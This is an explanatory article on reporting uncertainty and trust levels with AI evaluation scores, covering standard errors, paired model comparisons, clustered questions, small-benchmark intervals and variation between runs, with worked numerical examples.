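# Reporting uncertainty and trust levels with AI evaluation scores

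## What an evaluation number claims, and why it usually arrives alone

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI model does some kind of task. The result is usually one number, the score. Companies put scores in launch announcements, researchers use them to argue that a new method improves on an old one, and lawmakers have begun to write them into rules about which models need closer scrutiny. Published scores often come without an estimate of uncertainty, which is how far chance could have moved the score, or a trust level, which is a separate judgement of how far people can rely on the score for a given use.

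Suppose someone runs two language models, A and B, on the same 250 questions. A gets 210 right (84%) and B gets 200 right (80%). Each question is an item, and the items together with the rule for marking them make up a benchmark. Software called a harness puts each question into a prompt with some instructions, sends the prompt to the model and runs any tools the model calls, such as a calculator. It then extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with an answer key and records a 1 or a 0. The score is the average of those 250 ones and zeros. A reader who sees only "84%" doesn't learn what someone chose for the wording of the instructions, the length limit on replies, the amount of randomness in the model's output or the rule for what counts as an answer.

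### Four claims from one number

Someone who reads 84% against 80% in a table might take away any of these:

1. In this run, the harness marked 84% of A's answers correct.
2. A would score about 84% if someone tested it again.
3. A beats B on questions of this kind.
4. A is better than B at the work that the benchmark's name describes.

Anyone with the log can check the claim about this run by counting the items scored 1. If there are 210, the claim is true, even if the answer key has many mistakes.

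The prediction that A would score about 84% again is ambiguous, because it could refer to the same 250 questions or to 250 new ones. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even the same questions can produce a different total, and with new questions the score also depends on which ones are drawn. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the two cases separately. NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), defines them as benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one figure without making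 clear which of the two they mean to estimate.

The claim that A beats B on questions of this kind rests on a difference of ten answers out of 250. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes that such a difference may be real, or one model may have got lucky in the choice of questions. Separately, the comparison is valid only if the harness tested both models under fair conditions.

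The claim about the work itself needs another kind of evidence. Suppose the 250 items are multiple-choice questions about medicine. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people about how they use benchmarks in their jobs. One of them, a doctoral student who builds medical benchmarks, had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over well to clinical settings. Running A on another thousand such questions would measure its accuracy on multiple-choice medicine very precisely, but it would not show whether A is useful on a ward.

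### Repeatable and wrong

A score's target quantity is what the score should estimate, such as accuracy on all questions of a certain kind rather than only the 250 in the file. Physicists routinely distinguish random error, or noise, which varies between samples and runs and shrinks as the data grow, from systematic error, or bias, which pushes the score in one direction and does not shrink with more data. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, complains in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* that AI papers often leave out the systematic part. He presents his post as an extension of Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which works out the statistics of the random part in detail. Seryakov sees no universal method for dealing with hidden biases in an experiment's design, other than slowly testing one's assumptions.

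An invented example shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose the harness cuts off every reply at a fixed length. A answers briefly. B works through each problem at length first, and on 15 questions it is cut off just before giving a correct final answer, so the harness scores each of them 0. An evaluator repeats B's run four times and gets 199, 201, 200 and 200 right. The score barely changes between runs, but with a longer limit B would have got 215 right, or 86%, and finished ahead of A.

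Adding more questions would only make the wrong ranking look better established. With 2,500 items, B would lose about 150 answers to the cut-off instead of 15, so the four-point gap would remain while its margin of error narrowed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes this effect in real evaluations. Rewording the prompt, changing the model that marks the answers or changing the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) can move results enough to reverse a ranking. Ordinary confidence intervals leave out that variation, so they miss the true value more often as the data grow.

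Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and B's score is highly reliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the number. B's 80% is good evidence of what happened in the run but bad evidence that A beats B.

### The argument that bare scores mislead

The case against printing a score alone has three premises: readers draw conclusions that go beyond the recorded run, the errors they cannot see are often as large as the differences they act on, and they cannot work out those errors from the score. All three must be true of the same reader making the same decision. This is easy to overlook because the evidence for each premise tends to come from different people.

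Readers almost certainly take a score to mean something beyond the recorded run, because hardly anyone cares about the output of one run for its own sake. An AI team lead told Hardy and colleagues that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, a rule that only makes sense if beating the benchmark represents more general progress. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expect benchmarks to be of fundamental importance when regulators decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. A regulator who uses a score that way is also relying on the claim about real capability.

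Still, many users want only a rough ranking. The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed were comfortable using benchmarks for relative comparison, and a low score was more likely to rule out a model than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anybody launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A senior engineer compared scores to body weight, which helps track one person from week to week but doesn't help much in comparing two people's health. If that is how people use scores, a few points of error matter little to them.

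A rough ranking goes beyond the recorded run, because it is a modest guess about how the models will do elsewhere. If someone plans to test the top five models anyway, it doesn't matter whether the third and fourth should be swapped. A mistake matters more when it puts a model sixth that belongs in the top five, because that model won't be tested and the mistake won't be found.

Miller illustrates the size of the hidden errors with an example comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks: MATH (mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and MGSM (school mathematics in several languages). The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repetitions.

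| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only difference whose confidence interval excludes zero, even though Dreadnought scores higher on the other two evaluations, and by wider margins.

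Those numbers are made up, but real measurements point the same way. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores for AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as repairing software) vary by 2.2% to 6.0%, while papers often report improvements of only 2% to 3%. For question-and-answer tests, Miller found that the usual formula can understate random error by a factor of three when many questions concern the same passage of text. But these results come from particular benchmarks, and a few bad cases can't show that something happens "often" across all the comparisons people act on.

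If A had scored 84% and B 40% on the same 250 questions, luck could not plausibly explain the gap, and a confidence interval would probably add little. But a gap that large is only weak evidence against systematic error. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that predicted collapsed lungs from X-rays with high accuracy by detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images with drains in them.

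Readers can't work out the errors from the score alone. A model scores 84% with 210 right out of 250 and also with 21 right out of 25, but the second result is far less certain. Knowing that there were 250 questions helps, but it isn't enough to judge the comparison with B. The totals of 210 and 200 could come from a run in which A got everything right that B did, plus ten more, or from one in which the models disagreed on 90 questions, with A right on 50 and B on 40. The first would be strong evidence that A is better at this kind of question, while the second would be weak evidence. Telling them apart requires the answers to individual items. The cut-off that lost B 15 answers would be even harder to spot, because a percentage doesn't show whether the harness had a fault.

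The best reply is that experts already know this and discount scores. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score or by users' votes. Seven of the eight knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. According to the paper, all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as "weak priors" to narrow the search before trying models themselves. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew.

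Sadeghi and colleagues studied a very small sample of five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, whom they found through one university department and personal referrals. They do not claim that the results generalise. By their own count, six of the eight participants, not all of them, held this sceptical attitude. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, which seems inconsistent with the idea that all eight habitually used and distrusted them.

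Even if experts discount scores out of general suspicion, they would lower A's 84% and B's 80% alike, and A would stay ahead. To correct the ranking in the cut-off case, they would have to know that the fault lowered B's score by six points, and they couldn't know that from experience. One participant outside language research told Sadeghi and colleagues that they could not say what it means for a model to score 68% or 72% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Those scores are four points apart, like A's and B's. Participants also asked for confidence intervals so that they could see which models really differ, which suggests that they could not already make the adjustment themselves.

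So the argument against bare scores is stronger when a regulator applies a threshold to them than when someone uses them to make a shortlist. The overall harm depends mainly on how large the hidden errors are compared with the score differences people act on, and that has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

### Why the error bars are missing

Habit is a major reason that scores are usually reported without uncertainty. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which papers print the top score in bold without testing whether the lead is more than noise. Some do report uncertainty. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, popularised confidence intervals for its ratings, and the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave simple intervals for a number of benchmarks, though Miller considers some too narrow and others too wide. But ranking models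 in a table requires one figure per model, and overlapping intervals leave the order uncertain. All three of the language researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers expect a comparison with the current best model. The habit also appears in new work. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on one narrow class of models, found that 12 of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave neither intervals nor significance tests for their headline results.

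Cost also discourages repeat runs. Running A and B five times each instead of once means generating and marking 2,500 answers instead of 500, and the expense rises quickly for an agent that works for hours on each task. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Few people would pay that much again just to measure how much the score varies.

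The simplest error bar adds no cost, so cost can't fully explain why scores are reported without one. An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty due to the limited set of questions from the 250 ones and zeros already on disk. Inconvenience is part of the reason. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, points out that general statistics packages contain the necessary formulas but don't read the files that common harnesses produce, so somebody has to write code to connect the two. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also argues that the statistical tools already exist and that evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

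Commercial incentives are probably the most popular explanation, and the main source on them is the review by Eriksson and colleagues. It covers about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The team started from one well-known critique of benchmarks and followed its references and the later papers that cited it. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, which include poor documentation, tests that don't measure what they are supposed to, gaming, commercial roots, and risks that nobody has yet thought to test for. Because they included only papers that mainly criticised benchmarking, the review is useful for identifying what can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does.

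The studies in the review describe scores as marketing, used to attract customers and investors and to show a product ahead of its rivals. Some describe a direct conflict between publishing new models and evaluating them well. These incentives could discourage error bars. If a company announces 84% against a competitor's 80%, printing an interval that reaches below 80% weakens its claim to be ahead. But this motive doesn't show that companies calculate intervals and then withhold them, and academics with nothing to sell leave them out too.

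Sometimes the information no longer exists in usable form. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language model benchmarks, only four of which came with scripts for reproducing the results. If the evaluator kept only the average and discarded the item-by-item results, an outsider who wants to know how often A and B disagreed has to rerun the evaluation, and the company may have since withdrawn the version of the model that was tested.

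The last obstacle is the lack of an agreed way to state how far a score can be trusted. Random error is conventionally shown as a figure in brackets or a range after the score, but there is no accepted notation for "the questions may have been in the training data" or "the cut-off hurt the model that writes more". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance on which NIST asked for comments in early 2026, concedes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Eriksson and colleagues end their review by asking for standard methods of judging whether a benchmark deserves trust. They think this matters more than standardising the benchmarks themselves, and add that the usual shortcut, trusting the benchmarks that other papers cite most, isn't good enough for policy.

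## Uncertainty from a limited set of questions

If the test had used a different 250 questions on the same subject, A and B would probably have scored a little higher or lower, because some questions suit a model better than others and the selection is partly luck. This error is the easiest to estimate of those that a score alone doesn't show.

Miller assumes that the questions in a benchmark are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The target quantity is A's average score over that whole population, and 84% is an estimate of it. Benchmark creators rarely draw questions this way, which is a serious objection, but it is easier to judge after seeing what the assumption makes possible.

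### The standard error of a score

Let p be the share of the population that A would get right. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the total over n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

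standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so the evaluator substitutes the observed 0.84 and gets a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/250) = 0.0232, or 2.3 points. By the central limit theorem, the error of an average over many items approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A's 95% interval is therefore 84% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 79.5% to 88.5%. B's standard error is 2.5 points, and its interval is 75.0% to 85.0%.

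Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. The error also depends on the score. With 250 items, it is 3.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.4 points for one that scores 95%. For items that give partial credit, the evaluator should replace p(1 − p) with the measured variance of the item scores. Miller notes that the Llama 3 report used the formula for items scored 0 or 1 on partial-credit scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

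The 95% refers to repeated draws of 250 new questions. When A answers each question once, the interval also includes the random variation in A's answers, but separating that from the variation due to the choice of questions requires repeated runs. The interval doesn't account for systematic faults, so B's interval would not reveal that the harness had cut off 15 of its answers.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

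The quick way to compare A and B uses only their published scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.32² + 2.53²) = 3.4 points. The difference is then 4 ± 6.7 points, an interval from −2.7 to +10.7.

But A and B answered the same questions, so their errors are probably not independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. Suppose 188 questions were answered correctly by both models, 28 by neither, 22 only by A and 12 only by B. Subtracting B's result from A's gives +1 on 22 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 216. The average of these differences is 10/250, or 4 points as before. Their average square is 34/250 = 0.136, and subtracting the square of the average (0.0016)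 leaves a variance of 0.1344. The standard error is √(0.1344/250), or 2.3 points, so the difference is 4 points plus or minus 4.5.

In general, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of results rise and fall together. The gain from pairing therefore depends on how much the models agree about which questions are hard. Each row below has A at 84% and B at 80% on 250 items:

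| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation of results | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.87 | +1.6 to +6.4 |
| 22 | 12 | 0.55 | −0.5 to +8.5 |
| 50 | 40 | −0.22 | −3.4 to +11.4 |

In the last row, the models tend to fail on different questions, so the paired interval is wider than the one that treats them as independent, which is too narrow for such data. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, so pairing will usually narrow the interval without requiring more data.

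Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are tied, though many readers treat them that way. A's and B's intervals overlap in every row of the table, including the first, where A's lead is clear. Overlap is a poor test even when the scores are independent. A's and B's intervals would stop overlapping only if the scores were about 1.96 × (2.32 + 2.53) = 9.5 points apart, but a gap of 6.7 points is enough for the interval for the difference to exclude zero. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference always excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. This rule fails if the bars on the chart show only one standard error each way. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises that practice because it makes the uncertainty look about half its size.

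An interval that includes zero doesn't prove a tie either. With the 22–12 split, A could be eight points better than B. Only the 34 disagreements bear on which model is better, and if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Thirty-four tosses would split 22–12 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, so luck could explain the result, but the split is still some evidence of a difference.

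### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas treat every item as an independent draw. Many benchmark authors choose a passage of text first and then write several questions about it, so the independent draws are the passages. A model that misreads one passage may get all five questions about it wrong, and an evaluator learns less from those five results than from five results on different passages.

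Miller's correction adds a term to the ordinary variance. For every pair of items in the same group, it multiplies one item's distance from the average score by the other's, then sums the products. When results within a group tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. For groups of equal size m, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

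Suppose the 250 questions cover 50 passages with five questions each, and the correlation within a passage is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 250 questions give about as much precision as 114 independent ones. A's standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 2.3 points to 3.4, and its interval widens to 77.3%–90.7%.

Miller measured the correction on real results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

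| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 within each group, so 0.3 is a reasonable assumption. Correcting for clustering also changes a conclusion in Miller's invented comparison of Galleon and Dreadnought. Without the correction, the interval for the difference on MGSM would run from about −4.6 to −0.8, and Dreadnought would appear to have a real lead.

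The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. Qiu used one small mathematics model, and if it could solve one variant, it could usually solve the others. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical figure was 0.037. But a low correlation can matter when the groups are large. Scores on 40 tasks from two repositories varied 1.25 times as much as scores on 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500.

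Adding new sources to a benchmark reduces uncertainty much more than adding questions about existing ones. Doubling the invented test to 500 items would reduce A's standard error from 3.4 points to 3.2 if each existing passage had ten questions, and to 2.4 if 50 more passages were added instead.

### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can also run the calculation backwards, before paying for the test. Suppose A really is 4 points better than B across the population, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero. The required number of items is

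n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

where v is the variance of the item-by-item differences and d is the gap to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 is the extra margin that makes the test succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. With v = 0.1344 and d = 0.04, n comes to about 660.

The 250-item test is therefore much too small. It would detect a true 4-point gap only about 41% of the time. When it did detect the gap, it would exaggerate it, because an observed lead must exceed the 4.5-point margin to count as a detection. A researcher who publishes only the comparisons that detect a gap will overstate A's advantage even if every calculation is correct.

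The required number changes quickly with the circumstances:

- If only the two totals are available, so that the evaluator can't pair the results, it rises to about 1,440.
- If the questions come five to a passage and the differences have a within-passage correlation of 0.3, it rises to about 1,450 even with pairing.
- For a 2-point gap it is roughly 2,600.

In a similar case, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models with correlated scores takes 969 questions. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many of the hardest benchmarks have far fewer, partly because expert questions are expensive. In *Position*, a paper about error bars on small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost around $2 million to make. When they wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories,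 some with fewer than three problems.

### Small benchmarks and perfect scores

If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval extends to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both kinds of invalid interval in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

The formula fails here because it uses the observed score in place of the true accuracy. This causes little error when the two are close and the score is in the middle of the range. But after 20 correct answers out of 20, the true accuracy could easily be 95% or 90%, and at those values the standard error is not zero.

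The interval Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids the substitution by calculating the standard error from each possible value of p. It includes every p that is within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed score. For 20 out of 20, the condition is 1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 0.192p, so p must be at least 1/1.192, and the interval is 83.9% to 100%.

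A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same result. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which makes every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After 20 correct answers, the probability that the true accuracy is below x is x²¹. Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval of 83.9% to 99.9%. This is a 95% credible interval, meaning that, given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. On either method, a perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a model no better than A, which would get all 20 right about 3% of the time.

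Bowyer and colleagues measured how often the ordinary interval fails by simulating tests for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each one at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also fell short of its stated level. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one stayed close to theirs even on the smallest tests.

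If every accuracy is equally likely, so is every total score. A test with three questions has four possible totals (0, 1, 2 and 3), so half of all such tests end with every answer right or every answer wrong. In those cases the ordinary interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy, so a nominal 95% interval can contain it at most 50% of the time. This maximum rises to 82% with ten questions and 98% with 100. All-or-nothing results explain most of the shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions.

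The simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Repeat simulations therefore used accuracies bunched near the middle, top or bottom of the range. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but they generally covered the true accuracy at least as often as the ordinary ones. The case for the Bayesian approach is stronger on small tests with grouped questions or paired models. With grouped questions, Miller's clustered formula also fell short of its stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached its stated coverage.

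This makes little difference to A's 84%. Wilson's interval for 210 out of 250 is 78.9% to 88.0%, about half a point lower than the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the ordinary formula is safe, and argue that the better methods are just as easy to use. That seems right, though for a middling score on a few hundred ungrouped questions, the choice of formula matters far less than pairing.

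Bayesian methods can also estimate the probability that A is better than B, which is what most readers want to know. If we treat the two scores as independent and use uniform priors, the probability is about 88%. If we use only the 34 disagreements, with a uniform prior on how they split between the models, it is about 96%. The confidence interval for the difference, computed from the same data, includes zero. This evidence is enough to choose A if the models are equally priced and the choice can't wait, but a published claim that A is better would need more data.

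### The fixed questions and the wider population

So far the target has been what NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al.) calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, needs a different error bar. If A gives the same answer to a question every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 84%, with no uncertainty, because the evaluator has tried every question in a fixed set. If its answers vary, the only uncertainty comes from that variation.

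A formula from survey statistics connects the two cases by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − n/N) for a sample of n items from a finite population of N. If the 250 questions are a random half of a 500-question benchmark and the evaluator cares only about the full 500, A's standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. The multiplier is zero when the evaluator has run all 500 questions and one when the population is infinite. Much of the confusion about whether a benchmark score needs an error bar arises because people have different values of N in mind.

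Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The ordinary formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it included random variation from sampling questions even though the questions are fixed. The formula was valid for generalized accuracy, and running each item several times made the estimates more precise.

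They also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. A simple version gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and makes the log-odds of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. Suppose A has an 84% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty zero, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.66. On a question one unit harder, its log-odds are 0.66 and its chance is 66%. The mixed model treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, and averaging A's chances over that distribution gives A's generalized accuracy.

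The mixed model produced nearly the same accuracies as the simple averages but with narrower intervals. That precision depends on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of difficulties. NIST says evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. Results from 22 models give plenty of information about how hard each question is, but a team comparing only A and B would have much less and would have to rely more on the assumptions.

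The estimated difficulties are useful in themselves. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels were wrong.

The mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but differed more from one question to the next. On the logic problems, the pattern was reversed. An evaluator could not see this difference from the averages alone. To get a more precise score, the evaluator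 would gain relatively more from new questions on the table task and from repeated runs on the logic task.

### Benchmark questions are not a random draw

Benchmark authors take questions from old exams, from experts who happen to reply to an email, or from code repositories with tidy records. They don't draw them from an infinite population, because no such population exists. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the 95% in a 95% interval refers to hypothetical repetitions of a sampling procedure that nobody used.

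It is better to define the population by the process that produced the questions than to claim only benchmark accuracy. The interval then describes how much A's score would vary if the same people wrote another 250 questions in the same way. This claim is narrower than "accuracy at medicine" or "accuracy at coding", but somebody could test it by commissioning the second set. Claiming only benchmark accuracy is consistent and needs no population, but it gives up the claim that A is better than B at questions of this kind, which is usually why people run the test.

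Qiu's experiments are useful here because the draws were random. He repeatedly drew 100 problems from a fixed pool of GSM-Symbolic problems and checked whether the ordinary 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool. It did 99% of the time when all 100 problems came from different templates, but only 51% of the time when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The scores varied more than three times as much in the second case, while the intervals stayed about the same width. On SWE-bench Verified, the ordinary interval passed the same check 95% of the time for 40 randomly drawn tasks and 83% of the time when all 40 came from a single repository.

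The formula works when its assumption holds. When it doesn't, the size of the error depends on how the questions were clustered. The formula can also overstate the uncertainty. The 99% is higher than the nominal 95% partly because Qiu balanced the difficulty levels and drew a large share of the available templates, both of which make a sample more representative than the formula assumes.

Qiu also tried to repair the intervals by resampling whole sources from the data at hand. This raised the success rate to 85% with ten templates and achieved 53% with two repositories. With one repository it never succeeded, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ. Every benchmark has the same limitation with respect to who wrote it. If one team wrote all 250 questions, no calculation on the results can show how A would have done on another team's questions.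 Qiu got much better intervals, with success rates of 93% or more for single-attempt scores, by taking the missing correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. The equivalent for a whole benchmark would be to run A and B on several independently written tests of the same subject.

How questions are selected can also shift a score systematically. Qiu sampled SWE-bench repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the full-benchmark score, about the same as the gap between A and B.

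Errors of this kind lead some people to dismiss error bars altogether. In the comments on the blog post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (Jessica, 2025), an unnamed reader argues that systematic error is usually larger than sampling error, so reporting sampling error very precisely "only serves to confuse" and makes the results seem more rigorous than they are. Jessica shares the worry about false rigour but replies that critics of error bars have offered no other way to keep researchers' claims in line with their evidence.

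The commenter is probably right about the sizes in many cases, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a sampling interval can cast doubt on a claim even though it can't establish one. If chance in the choice of questions is enough to explain a lead, the lead is in doubt whether or not the selection was also biased. This is true of A's lead in the 22–12 split. A's lead in the 10–0 split is hard to explain by chance, so the next thing to check is where the questions came from.

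## Variation between runs, and reporting only the best one

The 95% interval for model A's score reflects both chance in which questions were on the test and randomness in A's answers. An evaluator who separates the two can work out how much a repeat run would narrow the interval. Because the answers vary between runs, developers can also easily raise a score by running the test several times and publishing only the best result.

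### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same reply.

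A model set to always pick the most probable token can still give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation can change with the number of other requests a server is handling and with how the chip schedules its work. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

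Once two runs differ by a single token, the model continues each from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on the same software repair task at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other wrote "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. For another of their agents, the typical pair of runs split at the 5th token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, so temperature 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it.

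Agents' scores also depend on things outside the model. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow or overloaded web services, rules for retrying after an error, and time limits. In their experiments, any question that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow connection could make a model fail a question it would otherwise have got right.

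### Splitting the variance

Suppose A could attempt every question many times. It would always get some questions right, always get others wrong, and get the rest right only some of the time. Let pᵢ be the probability that A answers question i correctly. The variance of A's attempts at question i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all questions is the within-item variance. The between-item variance is the variance of the pᵢ, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for A. The two add up to p(1 − p), the variance used in the previous section, which for A is 0.1344.

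Repeating the questions averages out only the within-item part. With n items and K runs of each,

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

If 0.04 of A's variance of 0.1344 is within-item, the remaining 0.0944 is between-item. Averaging five runs gives a variance of (0.0944 + 0.008)/250, and the standard error falls from 2.3 points to 2.0. Even unlimited runs would only lower it to 1.9, because A would still have answered just 250 different questions.

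Repeat runs help more with the comparison with B, because the randomness in the two models' answers is independent and pairing can't cancel it. In the 22–12 split, the item-by-item differences also happened to have a variance of 0.1344. If B's within-item variance is also 0.04, randomness in the answers accounts for 0.08 of that 0.1344, which repeat runs can remove.

| Runs of each question | Standard error of A's score | Standard error of A's lead over B |
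|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

If the five-run averages were still 84% and 80%, A's lead would be 4 points plus or minus 3.3, so the interval would no longer include zero.

Five runs of 250 questions are not equivalent to 1,250 independent answers, because an evaluator learns little about other questions from five attempts at the same one. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent would give A a standard error of 1.0 point, half the correct figure. Mustahsan and colleagues print this pooled formula as well as the correct split, so a reader who copies the wrong equation will get intervals that are much too narrow.

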